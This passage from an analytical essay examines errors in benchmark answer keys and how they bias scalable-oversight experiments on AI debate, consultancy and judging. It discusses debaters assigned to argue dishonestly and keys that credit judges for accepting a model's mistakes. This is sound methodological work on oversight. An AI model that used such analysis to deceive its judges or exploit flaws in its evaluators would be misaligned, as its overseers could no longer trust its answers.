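The team works for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so it had an interest in the results. The figures show no obvious favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, while the other six models gained an average of 9.2. The ranking also stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moved ahead of Qwen, with which it had been tied. However, if the repair had made the key agree more with models in general, all seven scores would have risen, and comparing the models with each other wouldn't show this.

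### Does the new key agree with the truth or with the models?

If models help choose a new answer key, their scores may rise either because the key is now right or because the auditors have adopted the models' answers. Suppose an audit examines 100 questions on which the models all disagree with the key. The models are right on 50, the key is right on 30, and both are wrong on 20.

| What the auditors do | Correct keys | Models' score |
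|---|---|---|
| Leave the key alone | 30 | 0% |
| Adopt the models' answer every time | 50 | 100% |
| Settle every question correctly | 100 | 50% |

The models' score rises however the auditors change the key, and it rises most when they defer to the models' answers. A large gain after a repair is therefore poor evidence that the repair was good.

Models played a considerable part in HLE-Verified. Its published prompts have one model repair a question after reading other models' answers, and another act as "the final adjudicator" between three proposed repairs. Zhai and colleagues say that model outputs were only auxiliary evidence and that experts made the final decisions, but they don't report how often the experts overruled the models.

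The scores are evidence that the experts did not copy the models' consensus wholesale. On the questions whose problem or answer changed, the seven models match the new key only 43% to 52% of the time. Copying should have produced much higher scores, at least if these models resemble the ones used in the repair.

A smaller bias is harder to rule out. Based on the 26% estimate, GPT-5.2's score was about 40% on the questions whose problem and answer stayed the same and 52% on the changed ones, while Grok 4.1's scores were about 24% and 43%. Auditors who favoured the models' answers would produce such a difference, but so would HLE's original filter. It tended to let easy questions through only when their keys were wrong, so correcting those keys would leave easy questions with right answers. We can't tell from the scores how much each explanation contributes.

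One published repair shows how difficult the judgement can be. The question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the hardware performs the two calculations differently, which leads to different rounding errors. The revised answer is exactly 1, as the theory implies.

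Zhai and colleagues say the original question confused engineering noise with theory. That objection is reasonable if the question is about the algorithm, but the question describes a sanity check, and someone running one on a real machine might need to know that the rate will fall just short of 1. A model that knows the theory and doesn't consider the hardware would give the revised answer, so the repair removed one of the two fields the original question combined. Adding "in exact arithmetic" or "on a typical GPU" would have made clear which answer was wanted.

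### Safeguards

Letting models suggest repairs is riskier than letting them flag questions, because a false repair puts a wrong answer in the key, while a false flag wastes an expert's time. Experts should therefore answer a flagged question before they see the key or any model's answer. They can then compare the original derivation with the proposed one, in random order and without being told which came from a model.

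The auditors can also test how easily a wrong solution persuades the reviewers. They could include questions whose answers are beyond doubt and pair each with a fluent but wrong solution from a model. If reviewers change five of 20 correct keys, their repairs to other questions need to be checked again.

It also helps to keep some models out of the audit and then score them on the old and new keys. If the models that took part gain 35 points and the excluded ones gain 20, the new key may contain some of the participating models' mistakes. Equal gains are less conclusive, because models from different developers often make the same errors. The item response audit has a similar limitation. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious questions, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out biases shared by the whole panel. For an oversight experiment, the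 excluded models should include the one whose answers people will judge.

Even experts who made no mistakes would leave some bias in an answer key if they checked only flagged questions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and strong models give the same wrong answer on 10 of those questions. An audit of the questions where the models' answers differ from the key could correct the other 40. The remaining 10 errors would all favour the models by giving them credit for wrong answers. To find such errors, experts also have to check some unflagged questions.

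### Estimating the errors that nobody flagged

A random sample of unflagged questions gives an estimate of how many errors the flags missed. In an invented audit of 1,000 questions, the auditors flag 100, and experts find that 60 of those are faulty. The experts also check 100 questions chosen at random from the other 900, and find four faulty ones. Then

estimated missed errors = 900 × 4/100 = 36

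The whole set would contain about 60 + 36 = 96 faulty questions, of which the flags caught 60, or 63%.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only four faulty questions. With four faults in a sample of 100, the true rate among unflagged questions could plausibly be between about 1% and 10%, or 10 to 90 missed errors. Finding 12 faults in a sample of 300 would give the same estimate but narrow the range to roughly 19 to 62 missed errors. Even if a sample of 100 contained no faults, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible.

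The experts should receive the flagged and unflagged questions mixed together, without knowing which are which. If they know that a question is unflagged, they may read it less carefully. They will still overlook some errors, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

The item response audit flagged 874 questions, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of them (about 710) wrong or debatable. GPT-5.4 also judged 3% of the unflagged questions wrong or debatable, which amounts to about 550 of the 18,290 in the analysis. The audit therefore found only about 56% of the questions that GPT-5.4 judged faulty, despite the high precision of its flags.

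For a cross-field set, having one mixed team check each of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged questions would cost about $45,000. A set of 50 questions could be rechecked completely for $11,250, without flags or sampling. If a larger set has some questions with simple joining steps and others with difficult ones, the auditors can sample more heavily from the difficult ones. They then have to estimate the missed errors in each group separately before adding the estimates together.

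### Repairs that add errors

A repair can introduce a new fault while removing an old one. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to look for flaws in multiple-choice tests and their revised versions. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a model, but the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option seemed correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero", and the model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Questions like this lower models' scores, which was the aim of the revision, but only because they have two right answers.

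By contrast, in GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of a common-sense test, the share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, while the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after telling them which writing errors to fix. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions contained a new error.

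These estimates come from AI judges, which are only moderately reliable. The best single model agreed with human annotators on 82% of decisions about writing errors, compared with 74% for always answering "no error". Many of the errors concern style and don't affect the answer key. The MMLU-Pro result is the most worrying for an answer key, because the recorded answer can't be defended if a second option is also correct.

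A repair can also leave a question free of flaws but change what it tests. According to Moore and Diana, Firoozi and colleagues had a system revise 20 economics questions. Item-writing experts found 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but a subject expert thought only 14 had kept their intended content. People also make mistakes when they repair questions. When Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their maths questions with MMLU-Redux, an expert revision of MMLU, the two agreed on 99. On the remaining question, an expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

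Other people are better judges of a repair than those who made it. Moore and Diana describe a comparison of 36 questions before and after revision, in which ten outside reviewers found no significant overall improvement. Four of the study's authors, who had first agreed on how to apply the criteria, preferred the revised versions. The difference may come from this training or from the authors' involvement. Moore and Diana recommend that people who don't know which version is the original judge whether the repair removed the fault and whether it added another.

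In a cross-field question, a correct repair to one part can leave the final answer wrong. Suppose an auditor corrects the legal limit in the river question from 10 micrograms per litre to 12. The 24-hour mean is still 10.6, so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". A lawyer who checks only the legal claim will approve the correction and may never look at the final answer. After any change to a component claim, someone qualified should therefore redo the joining step, and a validator who hasn't seen either version should then check the question.

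The makers should publish the corrected key under a new version number, because scores on different versions aren't comparable. The same model, GPT-5.2, scores 33% on the original HLE and 43% on HLE-Verified. Other test sets may have copied the old errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found mistakes from GSM8K in later tests built from it, sometimes in many variants of the same question.

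The old wrong answers are worth keeping on record because a model that matches them unusually often may have been trained on the published key. In the same audit, one model built to score other models' responses agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on some tests, compared with 38% for similar models. That is a good reason to check the model's training data, but it doesn't prove the model was trained on the answers, since it may follow the same faulty rule as the people who wrote them.

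## What wrong labels do to oversight experiments

Even a careful audit will miss some wrong answer keys. In an oversight experiment, a judge who works out the right answer to a question with a wrong key loses a mark, and a judge who falls for the wrong answer gains one. How badly this distorts the results depends on how many keys are wrong and whether the errors are random.

### Random errors

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. Let ε be the share of wrong keys and *a* the judge's true accuracy. A judge matches the key by being right when the key is right, or wrong when the key is wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with which questions the judge gets right, then

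measured accuracy = *a*(1 − ε) + (1 − *a*)ε = ε + *a*(1 − 2ε)

The table uses 15.4% for ε. That is HLE's expert disagreement rate, borrowed here only as a plausible size.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 63.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

A judge who is always right scores only 84.6%, the ceiling shown in the first row. An experimenter who expects 100% will mistake errors in the key for errors by the judge. A score well above the ceiling would suggest that ε is too high or that the judge has learned to predict the key's errors.

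Random errors pull every score towards 50%. The gap between a method that makes judges 80% accurate and one that makes them 70% accurate shrinks from 10 points to 6.9, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions for each method, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two measured accuracies. With a perfect key, that is about 290 questions. With 15.4% of the keys wrong, it is about 720.

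Collecting more judgements on the same questions doesn't correct wrong labels. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies on 121 claims about COVID-19, so each claim came up about four times under each method. If six of the 121 labels were wrong, another 400 sessions on these claims would still be scored against the same six wrong labels.

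The formula also needs adjusting when experimenters turn multiple-choice questions into two-way choices. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by pairing the recorded answer with one of the other options at random. If the recorded answer to a four-option question is wrong, the other option shown has a one-in-three chance of being right. Otherwise the debaters argue for two wrong answers, and the judge cannot choose correctly. If 15.4% of the original keys were wrong and judges split evenly when both answers were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 90%, and a 10-point gap would shrink to 7.9 points. The scores would be less distorted than with true yes-or-no questions, but about one debate in ten would be between two wrong answers.

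### How much of the gap a method closes

Experimenters often want to know how far a method brings non-experts towards expert performance. The usual measure is

share of the gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (ceiling − unassisted)

Suppose judges are 70% accurate alone and 80% accurate with help, and experts are always right. Help then closes 10/30, or 33%, of the gap between unaided judges and experts. With a label error rate ε of 15.4%, the measured scores become 63.8%, 70.8% and 84.6%, and the share of the gap closed is 6.9/20.8, still 33%. Random label errors don't change this share because they shrink both differences by the same factor.

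They cancel only if the experimenter measures the ceiling against the same labels. Someone who assumes that experts would score 100% gets 6.9/36.2, or 19%, and concludes that the method works only a little more than half as well as it really does.

Bowman and colleagues had no experts, so they compared their results with published estimates. On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model's help, while the estimate for experts was 90%. By these figures, the help closed 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts. But the 90% is a hypothesised score for a committee of experts. The share would be 66% if real experts matched the answer keys only 84.6% of the time, and 48% if they matched them 95% of the time.

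Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report both kinds of ceiling in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and hid the texts from the judges. AI judges scored 48% without help and 75.6% after reading debates, while an AI judge that could read the text scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap, and random label errors should have little effect on that figure.

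Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 60% without help and 88% with debate. Khan and colleagues took their ceiling of 89% from QuALITY's makers, and they describe it as a lower bound because they kept only questions on which the original readers had all agreed. Debate closed 97% of the gap between unaided judges and that ceiling, but only 70% if the ceiling is set at 100%. The same experiment can therefore suggest that debate makes judges almost as good as people who have read the story, or that it leaves nearly a third of the gap open.

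### Errors that favour one method

Random errors in answer keys hide differences between oversight methods, but systematic errors can reverse them. Suppose some keys mark a common misconception as correct. Judges who already believe it will match those keys without any help, and a method that leads them to the right answer will lower their scores.

Let *g* be the method's gain in true accuracy on questions with right keys, and *h* its gain on questions with wrong keys. Then

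true gain = (1 − ε)*g* + ε*h*

measured gain = (1 − ε)*g* − ε*h*

When *g* and *h* are equal, the measured gain is the true gain times 1 − 2ε, as before. But a good method might help most where judges start with a misconception. If *g* is 10 points and *h* is 50, the results are:

| Share of wrong keys | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 15.4% | 16.2 points | 0.8 points |
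| 20% | 18.0 points | −2.0 points |

In the last row, a method that makes judges much more accurate appears to make them slightly less accurate. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Judges sometimes start out with misconceptions. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges chose the true statement only 41.3% of the time before reading a debate. Random label errors pull the expected score towards 50% but can't push it below. So unless this result was due to chance, either the judges or the answer keys were systematically wrong.

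Systematic errors in an answer key can also make an oversight method look better than it is. If the key contains the AI model's own mistakes, judges who defer to the model get credit for accepting them.

In debate, the experimenter also uses the key to decide which debater to call honest. Suppose the limit in the river question is 12 micrograms per litre for a 24-hour mean. The mean is 10.6, so the right answer is "no", but the question's writer compares the limit with the peak of 28.3 and records "yes". The debater labelled honest must then defend "yes". The debater labelled dishonest persuades the judge by pointing out that the limit applies to a mean, and the experimenter records a successful deception.

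Wrong keys may be hard to spot in debate transcripts. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common problem was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer. A wrong key can produce the same problem, because a debater defending a false answer marked "correct" has little to say for it. Their questions had unusually good keys, so wrong keys probably explain few of their cases. With a less reliable key, an experimenter could easily blame the debater for a mistake in the key.

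Giving the debaters sources doesn't necessarily help. In one of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the debaters received GPQA questions with an article explaining the recorded answer, and the judge could see only the extracts the debaters chose. If the recorded answer was wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had to argue against the article.

### Why the most interesting cases have the worst labels

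An oversight method is most valuable when the model is wrong, so experimenters often report separately how judges did on the questions the model got wrong. They identify these questions by comparing the model's answers with the key, but the key is most likely to be wrong where the two disagree.

In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people discussed two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that was 75% accurate on them. Reading arguments for both answers before the discussion gave no overall advantage, but it helped on questions that the model had answered incorrectly. If 5% of the keys were wrong at random, about 16% of the model's answers marked incorrect would be right. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, the figure would be 53%. A judge who rejected one of these right answers would get credit for resisting a mistake.

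The actual error rate in that study may be much lower than either figure. Still, a method that makes judges more sceptical of the model will look better on mislabelled questions, whether or not it helps them find mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that weak judges did much better with debate than with consultancy when the AI had chosen the wrong answer. Label errors could explain some of that difference but, given its reported size, are unlikely to explain all of it.

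Cross-field questions add another version of this problem, because the errors may cluster in the joining step. In a hypothetical experiment, 5% of the keys are wrong for 100 disputes about component claims, and 25% are wrong for 100 disputes about joining steps. Debate raises the judges' true accuracy from 60% to 75% on both kinds, but the measured gain is 13.5 points on the component claims and 7.5 on the joining steps. Although this difference comes entirely from the wrong keys, the experimenter would probably report the plausible and important finding that debate works less well when judges have to combine several fields.

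### Where experimenters got their keys

Most of the best-known experiments took their answer keys from existing test sets. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also used QuALITY in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, but with human debaters, most of whom were members of a university debate team.

| Experiment | Year | Questions | Basis of the key | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 2022 | 100 per condition from each of MMLU and QuALITY | Published labels | On QuALITY, 48.6% alone and 76.8% with a model's help |
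| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | Hard QuALITY questions, in 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies | Published labels on which all untimed readers agreed | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Hard QuALITY questions | Published labels that all untimed readers chose and called unambiguous | Human judges: 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | 128 from each of nine tasks | Published labels | Debate beat consultancy on every task |
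| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | 121 claims about COVID-19 | Experts' checks against journal articles | 70.1% with debate, 60.0% with consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues | 2026 | 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles | Test programs and hidden solutions | Debate helped in three of five pairs of models |

In the QuALITY experiments, Michael and colleagues used only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. This resembles GPQA's comparison of experts and non-experts, except that anyone can become an expert by reading the story. Three to five people with unlimited time had checked each answer.

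Even so, some answer keys were doubtful. After each debate, Michael and colleagues showed the debaters the recorded answer and asked how correct it was. The debaters called it totally ambiguous or arguable in 10% of cases, and leaned towards incorrect or said it was definitely incorrect in another 3%. Counting an ambiguous answer as half right, Michael and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%. They add that it could be higher, because debaters can sometimes guess the intended answer even when they think it is wrong.

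This check is useful and takes little extra work, since each debate already involves two people who have studied the evidence and looked for faults in each other's case. But the debaters had just spent the session arguing for one of the answers, which may have biased their ratings.

Michael and colleagues also looked for the cause of each wrong judgement, and blamed a bad question for 13% of those in debate and 4% of those in consultancy. Judging by the other percentages, these were three cases out of 24 and one out of 25, too few to show that bad questions hurt debate more. The analysis covers only wrong judgements, so it leaves out bad questions on which the judge agreed with the answer key.

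The estimated ceiling affects another of their findings. Judges of human debates who were at least 95% sure matched the key only 88% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. But if 7.5% of the keys were wrong at random, judges who were really right 97% of the time would match the key only 90% of the time. Much of the overconfidence could therefore come from the labels. (Michael and colleagues had told the judges to predict which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. The judges should have allowed for bad keys, and in that sense they were still too confident.)

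That instruction was fair to the judges, who knew how the questions came about and got feedback after every debate. But it rewards judges for learning what mistakes question writers tend to make. Supervisors of AI systems can't use that skill, because a real problem, such as one about a polluted river, has no question writer. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about ambiguous questions, whose meaning in real use depends on why the person is asking.

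Rahman and colleagues had a different problem, because they deliberately chose claims on which people hold strong beliefs. They used GPT-4o to screen the claims for qualities such as being verifiable and not depending too much on the date, then made the final selection by hand. Before any debate, judges with mainstream beliefs scored 64.2% and sceptics 62.0%. The gap should have been much larger if the labels had simply recorded mainstream opinion. This is mildly reassuring, although it doesn't rule out labels that later research has made outdated.

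Elasky and colleagues' labels come from programs, but the labels can still be wrong. In the programming problems, a solution counted as correct if it passed a set of tests. An AI model wrote many of these tests to catch wrong solutions that the original tests had let through. Any faulty solution that still passes is labeled "correct", so an AI critic that finds the fault and convinces the judge lowers the judge's score. These errors are probably less common than errors in answer keys made by people, but they all make the better critic look worse.

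None of these experiments appears to use questions that require expertise in several fields. MMLU and GPQA questions belong to single subjects, the QuALITY stories require no specialist knowledge, and programming problems and grid puzzles require one kind of skill. A claim about COVID-19 may touch on several fields, but its label records what particular articles found.

Yin and colleagues designed their method for such questions, with each specialist only ruling out one option. The method is also more sensitive to mistakes than an ordinary key. If specialists wrongly rule out the right answer in a share η of cases, then with *K* options

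estimated accuracy = *a* − η(*Ka* − 1)

With four options and η at 5%, a model that is 80% accurate scores 69% under this method. It would score about 76% on an ordinary key with 5% of its answers wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest combining the specialists' rejections with a few ordinary labels. If those labels are reliable, they could also show how often specialists rule out the right answer.

Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of their items, all from machine learning, are valid. Few studies report such an estimate. They consider their accuracy figures optimistic for real oversight, because planted flaws are tidier than natural ones. Faulty items will usually lower these figures, so it is hard to say whether the published accuracies are too high or too low.

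### Remedies and what they cost

If errors are random, the cheapest remedy is to use more questions. In the first example, an experimenter with a noisy key needed 430 extra questions. Writing them at GPQA's rate of about $50 each would cost about $21,500, plus the judges' time. Having two mixed teams test 290 questions to a high standard would cost about $544,000, based on the earlier estimate of $375,000 for 200.

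The calculation changes when each judgement takes a long time to collect. Michael and colleagues needed from February to August to collect 413 sessions. Comparing two methods on 720 questions would take 1,440 sessions, with one session per question for each method.

Adding questions also doesn't correct systematic errors, which is the main reason to build a small, heavily checked set. But with only 50 questions and one judgement per question under each method, an experimenter could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. With six judges per question, this threshold would fall to about 14 points if the correlation between judgements on the same question were 0.2, which is a guess. Such a set is enough to show that a method works very well or that a large result from a noisy set was false, but not to settle a dispute over five points.

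Experimenters can combine the two by running the full experiment on a large set that includes the checked items. If the method helps by 7 points on the full set and by 10 on the checked items, random errors could explain the difference. If it helps on the checked items but hurts on the rest, the keys need rechecking.

Reporting results by label confidence takes almost no extra work if the answer key's makers recorded a probability for each label. A true gain of 10 points should appear as about 9.4 points where labels are 97% likely to be right and about 5.8 points where they are 79% likely to be right. A much larger drop would suggest that the errors are systematic or that the method works less well on difficult items. These explanations are hard to separate without further checks, and with only 100 items in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or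 more.

A more direct remedy is to re-adjudicate the questions where judges disagree with the key. Suppose a method makes judges 80% accurate on 200 questions, 15.4% of which have wrong keys. The judges will appear to get about 60 wrong, but on about 25 of these the key is wrong. Correcting those 25 keys seems like an obvious improvement.

But the recheck can only raise scores, because nobody has checked the 140 questions the judges seem to get right, and on about six of those they match a wrong key. After the correction, the method that makes judges 80% accurate scores 83%, and one that makes them 70% accurate scores 75%. The gap between them is 8.5 points, so the recheck has undone about half of the shrinkage, but both scores are now too high.

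Adjudicators should therefore also check a random sample of the questions on which the judge and the key agree, and weight each error they find there to account for the agreements they didn't check. As in any audit of a key, they should first answer each question themselves, without knowing whether it is in dispute. Here they also shouldn't know which method the judge used. At $225 per question, having a mixed team check 60 disagreements and 60 agreements would cost about $27,000.

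The last remedy is to adjust the scores by reversing the first formula:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This turns 70.8% back into 80%. It requires no new data if the experimenter knows ε, but nobody knows ε exactly. Sampling error alone gave HLE's 15.4% estimate a range of about 10% to 20%, and over that range the adjusted accuracy runs from 76% to 85%. The adjustment also widens the margin of error and the gap by the same factor, so the experiment still needs about 720 questions per method. If the errors are systematic, the formula can make a misleading result look more precise.

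An experimenter with a small budget could have debaters rate each key, then report results by label confidence and spend any remaining money rechecking a sample in both directions. It is better to write the rules for changing a key before seeing which method is ahead, because it is tempting to look harder for errors when the result is disappointing.

### Whether noisy sets still rank methods correctly

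One could reply that experimenters mostly want to know which method is better, and that they can still learn this with a noisy key. GPQA's first author similarly thinks a test for AI models can be useful even if it has many mistakes, because the main effect of the mistakes is that scores near the top stop being meaningful. HLE-Verified supports this to some extent, since correcting hundreds of questions left the models' ranking almost unchanged.

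The reply is right in principle about random errors. As long as fewer than half of the keys are wrong, a more accurate judge has a higher expected score. When a noisy experiment finds a clear advantage, as Khan and colleagues' did, random errors are a reason to think the true advantage is larger than the measured one.

With few questions, though, the better method may not score higher. If one method makes judges 80% accurate and another 70%, and each gets 100 questions, the worse one will score higher about 5% of the time with a perfect key and about 15% of the time when 15.4% of its answers are wrong. A noisy key also makes a finding of no difference weaker evidence that the methods are equally good. Kenton and colleagues found that on tasks where judges and debaters had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Label errors could have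 hidden part of a modest benefit there, but they could not have hidden a large one.

Systematic errors in an answer key are a more serious problem than random ones, and they may matter more when comparing oversight methods than when comparing AI models. A model that knows more will usually do better on most of the questions in a test, so a few wrong labels rarely change its rank. But oversight methods differ in how readily they lead a judge to give up an intuitive answer or reject the model's. If the wrong labels tend to match the intuitive answer, or the model's, they will favour methods that make the judge more likely to stick with that answer.

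Someone deciding whether a method is safe to rely on also needs to know how accurate it is, not just how it ranks against others. Suppose one method makes judges 95% accurate and another 99%. The second lets through a fifth as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal to an organisation that checks thousands of decisions. With 15.4% of the keys wrong, the two methods appear to fail 18.9% and 16.1% of the time, and the number of questions needed to tell them apart rises from about 280 per method to about 2,950.
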